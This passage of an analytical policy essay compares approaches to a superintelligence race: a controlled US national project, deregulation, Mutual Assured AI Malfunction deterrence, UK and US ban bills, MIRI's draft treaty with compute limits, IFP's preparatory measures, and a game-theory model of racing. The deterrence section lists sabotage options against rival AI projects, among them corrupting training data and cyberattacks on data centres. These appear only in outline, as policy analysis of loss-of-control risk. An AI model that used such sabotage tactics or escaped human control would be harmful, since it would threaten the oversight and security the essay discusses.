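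Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should build such a project, but her design addresses part of the objection. A board with legal authority from Congress would approve or refuse the training of each new model. Work would stop at set checkpoints until staff made a positive case that it was safe to continue. Either technical staff or leaders could also call an emergency pause. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

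These features would make an accident less likely, but they would do little to reduce China's fear of losing. A board that can halt the project also fits badly with a mandate to race. Members of Congress who had funded the project to beat China would probably press the board to approve the next model whenever China seemed close.

Removing rules on AI companies is a cheaper way to race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by the states, but it never became law. Supporters had warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that removing rules does not buy security, because many of them protect against the threats that worry security officials. Checking where a video came from helps counter AI-generated disinformation, and screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder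 for a small group to build a bioweapon with an AI's help. In the long run, he argues, deregulation would remove the tools for keeping AGI under human control, while competition would give each country a reason to deploy it first.

A supporter of racing could reply that American rules do not bind the foreign developers whose open models a terrorist can download. This is a good argument against relying on rules for models, but not against DNA screening, because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whichever model helped to design the pathogen. Abiri's argument is also weaker against the Commission's plan than against deregulation, because a state project could be as tightly controlled as the original Manhattan Project.

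### Deter: the threat to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues published their own strategy in March 2025. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. A state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence is in danger whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. It will therefore sabotage the project, and a rival that expects this has little reason to pursue superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not they recognise it.

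The threatened state could respond with increasing force:

1. Espionage. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what they are building.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattack. The state disables a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attack. It strikes the data centre or its power supply.
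5. Wider hostilities. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They consider the threat credible because attack is much easier than defence. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

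The standoff will also remain stable only if several conditions hold. Each side must know which projects the other would attack and how, or it may mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments must keep large stocks of AI chips away from groups that threats would not deter, and they should build data centres far from cities. They also need to distinguish data centres used to pursue superintelligence from those that run chatbots. Neither side should try to make its data centres invulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar restriction in 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other's missiles.

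The hardest condition to meet is probably knowing when to act. An advance in software, unlike a missile launch, may not be visible. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that automated research could fit a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a spy agency with five-week-old information would have missed as much progress as now takes about a year.

Covert sabotage has another weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it partly because training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may not notice an attack. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a bug won't learn that racing leads to attacks, and sabotage obvious enough to make this clear is also obvious enough to provoke retaliation.

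Hendrycks and colleagues answer that both sides must know about the readiness to attack, even if they do not notice every attack. The threat of attack also gives governments a reason to accept inspections, since a country that can show its data centre is harmless has less to fear. One speculative idea is to let an AI inspector read a project's code and report only whether the project complies. Their answer is reasonable, but it makes deterrence depend on much of the same verification a treaty would need. They do not expect the standoff to last indefinitely, and they hope states will use the time to develop such checks.

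### Prohibit: two bills and a draft treaty

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel told MPs "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He compared such a system to a rogue power stationed inside the country's data centres.

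ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an earlier published draft, defines superintelligence by its power over the state. The term covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This avoids disputes about what counts as intelligence. But by the time a prosecutor could prove that a system met the definition, it might be too late to stop it. The draft therefore also controls three kinds of precursor:

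- Resources. Designated suppliers of computing power must record who their customers are and what they use it for, and report their capacity to the government.
- Skills. Developers must take precautions, such as filtering training data, against improving an AI's ability to break into computers, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction.
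- Accelerants. The draft names one, automated AI research, and makes deliberate work on it a crime.

An individual who deliberately or recklessly worked towards superintelligence, or who deliberately automated AI research, could go to prison for life. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The home secretary could send inspectors to test a model. If the model's skills were becoming dangerous, the home secretary could also order the developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule.

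The ban on automated research would affect companies immediately. It would apply when AI shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. Anthropic's models already do most of the work on about a quarter of its research tasks, under human supervision. The same work could be illegal in London if a researcher only checked each stage afterwards instead of approving it beforehand.

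The prohibitions would also bind the Crown, including the Ministry of Defence, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. As drafted, they could make it an offence for a defence laboratory to train an AI to break into enemy networks autonomously, even if the laboratory was not trying to build superintelligence. A defence secretary is unlikely to accept that without an exemption.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, though it does not dismiss the danger. Baroness Lloyd said in a reply that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were considering narrower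 measures against risks to national security.

The main objection is that a British ban would not stop anyone else. When peers separately proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent others from developing or misusing such systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026). ControlAI's draft would apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. A laboratory could move its research to California, and Britain might then know less about it.

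Supporters see the ban as the first step towards a treaty. The draft would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban and to hold a ministerial meeting on it every six months. Sobel wants AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. A country that asks others to give up superintelligence is more persuasive if it has already done so, although Britain would be giving up much less than the United States or China.

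The bill has little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short case for new legislation, and such bills rarely pass without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for its second reading and described it as unlikely to go much further. Burnham's Manchester Compact, which he proposed at the end of that month, calls for human control of AI but not for a ban.

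In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. Mondaq describes it as a ban on superintelligence and a broader moratorium on developing the technology until the country has safety regulations. Pinsent Masons expected the Republican majority to block it. A new version might do better once the Democrats take over Congress in January, but Donald Trump could veto it.

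The most detailed plan for a global ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. No government has adopted the text, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

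Their treaty would ban any new training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. By the usual estimate (6 × parameters × tokens), a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that limit. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the limit.

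To enforce the limits, governments would track AI chips from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. As a rough estimate, if 16 hidden chips each performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the upper one. Chip controls would therefore be much better at stopping large secret training runs than small ones.

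Better algorithms also make AI more capable with the same computing power, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research. They would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This seems the weakest part of the plan, because inspectors would find it harder to detect what a researcher has worked out on paper than to count chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would hold. Armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues reply that verification is practical because frontier training requires thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Their proposed treaty would also allow members to disrupt a project that broke the rules, which makes it more similar to MAIM than a voluntary pause is.

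Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments might abuse the controls. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the race more dangerous. They do not recommend that the United States stop alone, since they estimate that this would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The US–China dialogue agreed in September is far more limited than anything they propose.

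### Prepare: measures that make sense under most forecasts

The Institute for Progress published its 23 recommendations in August 2026, after employees of AI companies had called on governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweighed the disadvantages, but they wanted the government to be able to do it. They would first set a threshold at which automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give the company incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They argue that this will be impossible unless preparations begin now.

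They chose measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger never appeared. The measures also had to focus on serious and irreversible harm and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. They should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator likely to be misused.

For example, Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research. They would leave much of this voluntary, but ask Congress to require openness about risk management and incidents. They point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The bill would fill an important gap, because European law may not cover a model that only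 does research in its developer's own laboratory. Officials could support it whether they expect AGI in two years or in forty.

The list's broad appeal also limits what it can achieve, because measures that would do little harm if the danger proved imaginary are seldom strong enough to deal with a danger that is close. Scher and colleagues warn that a halt could become harder to enforce with every year of delay, as chips spread and AI speeds up its own development.

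Fist and colleagues can reasonably reply that any treaty would need the verification technology on their list. They also fear that a public backlash could produce badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. But a government that adopted all 23 recommendations would still have to decide at some point whether to slow AI development.

### How a small disagreement leads to opposite policies

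Much of the dispute between these proposals concerns the chance of disaster. An invented example shows how little two advisers need to disagree before they recommend opposite policies. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If there is no disaster, they receive these benefits, with state A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| A races | 80, 20 | 45, 45 |

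A disaster gives each state −1,000 instead. Its probability is p if one state races, 2p if both do, and zero if neither does. State A can therefore expect:

- Both hold back: 50
- Only A races: 80(1 − p) − 1,000p = 80 − 1,080p
- Only B races: 20(1 − p) − 1,000p = 20 − 1,020p
- Both race: 45(1 − 2p) − 1,000 × 2p = 45 − 2,090p

If B holds back, A gains by racing as long as p is below about 2.8 per cent (80 − 1,080p > 50). If B races, A gains by joining in as long as p is below about 2.3 per cent (45 − 2,090p > 20 − 1,020p).

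Racing is therefore better when p is below about 2.3 per cent, and holding back is better when p is above about 2.8 per cent, whatever the other state does. Between those values, each state does best by doing the opposite of the other. Each would therefore like to convince the other that it will race whatever happens, but if both commit to racing in order to be believed, they get the worst result.

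Suppose one adviser puts p at 2 per cent and another puts it at 3 per cent:

| Estimate of p | If B holds back | If B races | Advice to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Race: 58.4; hold back: 50 | Race: 3.2; hold back: −0.4 | Race |
| 3% | Race: 47.6; hold back: 50 | Race: −17.7; hold back: −10.6 | Hold back |

Both calculated correctly, and no available test could show which estimate is right. Real experts disagree by much more than one percentage point. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Officials have also differed over how much risk to accept. Hendrycks and colleagues write that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. The 2.3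 per cent threshold is nearly 8,000 times that limit.

Even the adviser who recommends racing should want an enforceable agreement. At 2 per cent, two racing states can expect 3.2 each, while two that hold back get 50 each. But either state could raise its expected result to 58.4 by cheating, so the agreement would last only if each could detect cheating in time to respond. A credible threat of sabotage could also help if it lowered a cheat's expected result below 50.

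The model omits companies, other countries and the possibility that sabotage leads to war. It treats p as known and equal for both states, although a government may trust its own engineers more than its rival's. Neither state in the model can race with better safeguards, which might lower p, or punish the other in a later round. The value of −1,000 for disaster is also arbitrary. At −10,000, the thresholds would fall to about 0.25 and 0.30 per cent, and both advisers would recommend holding back.
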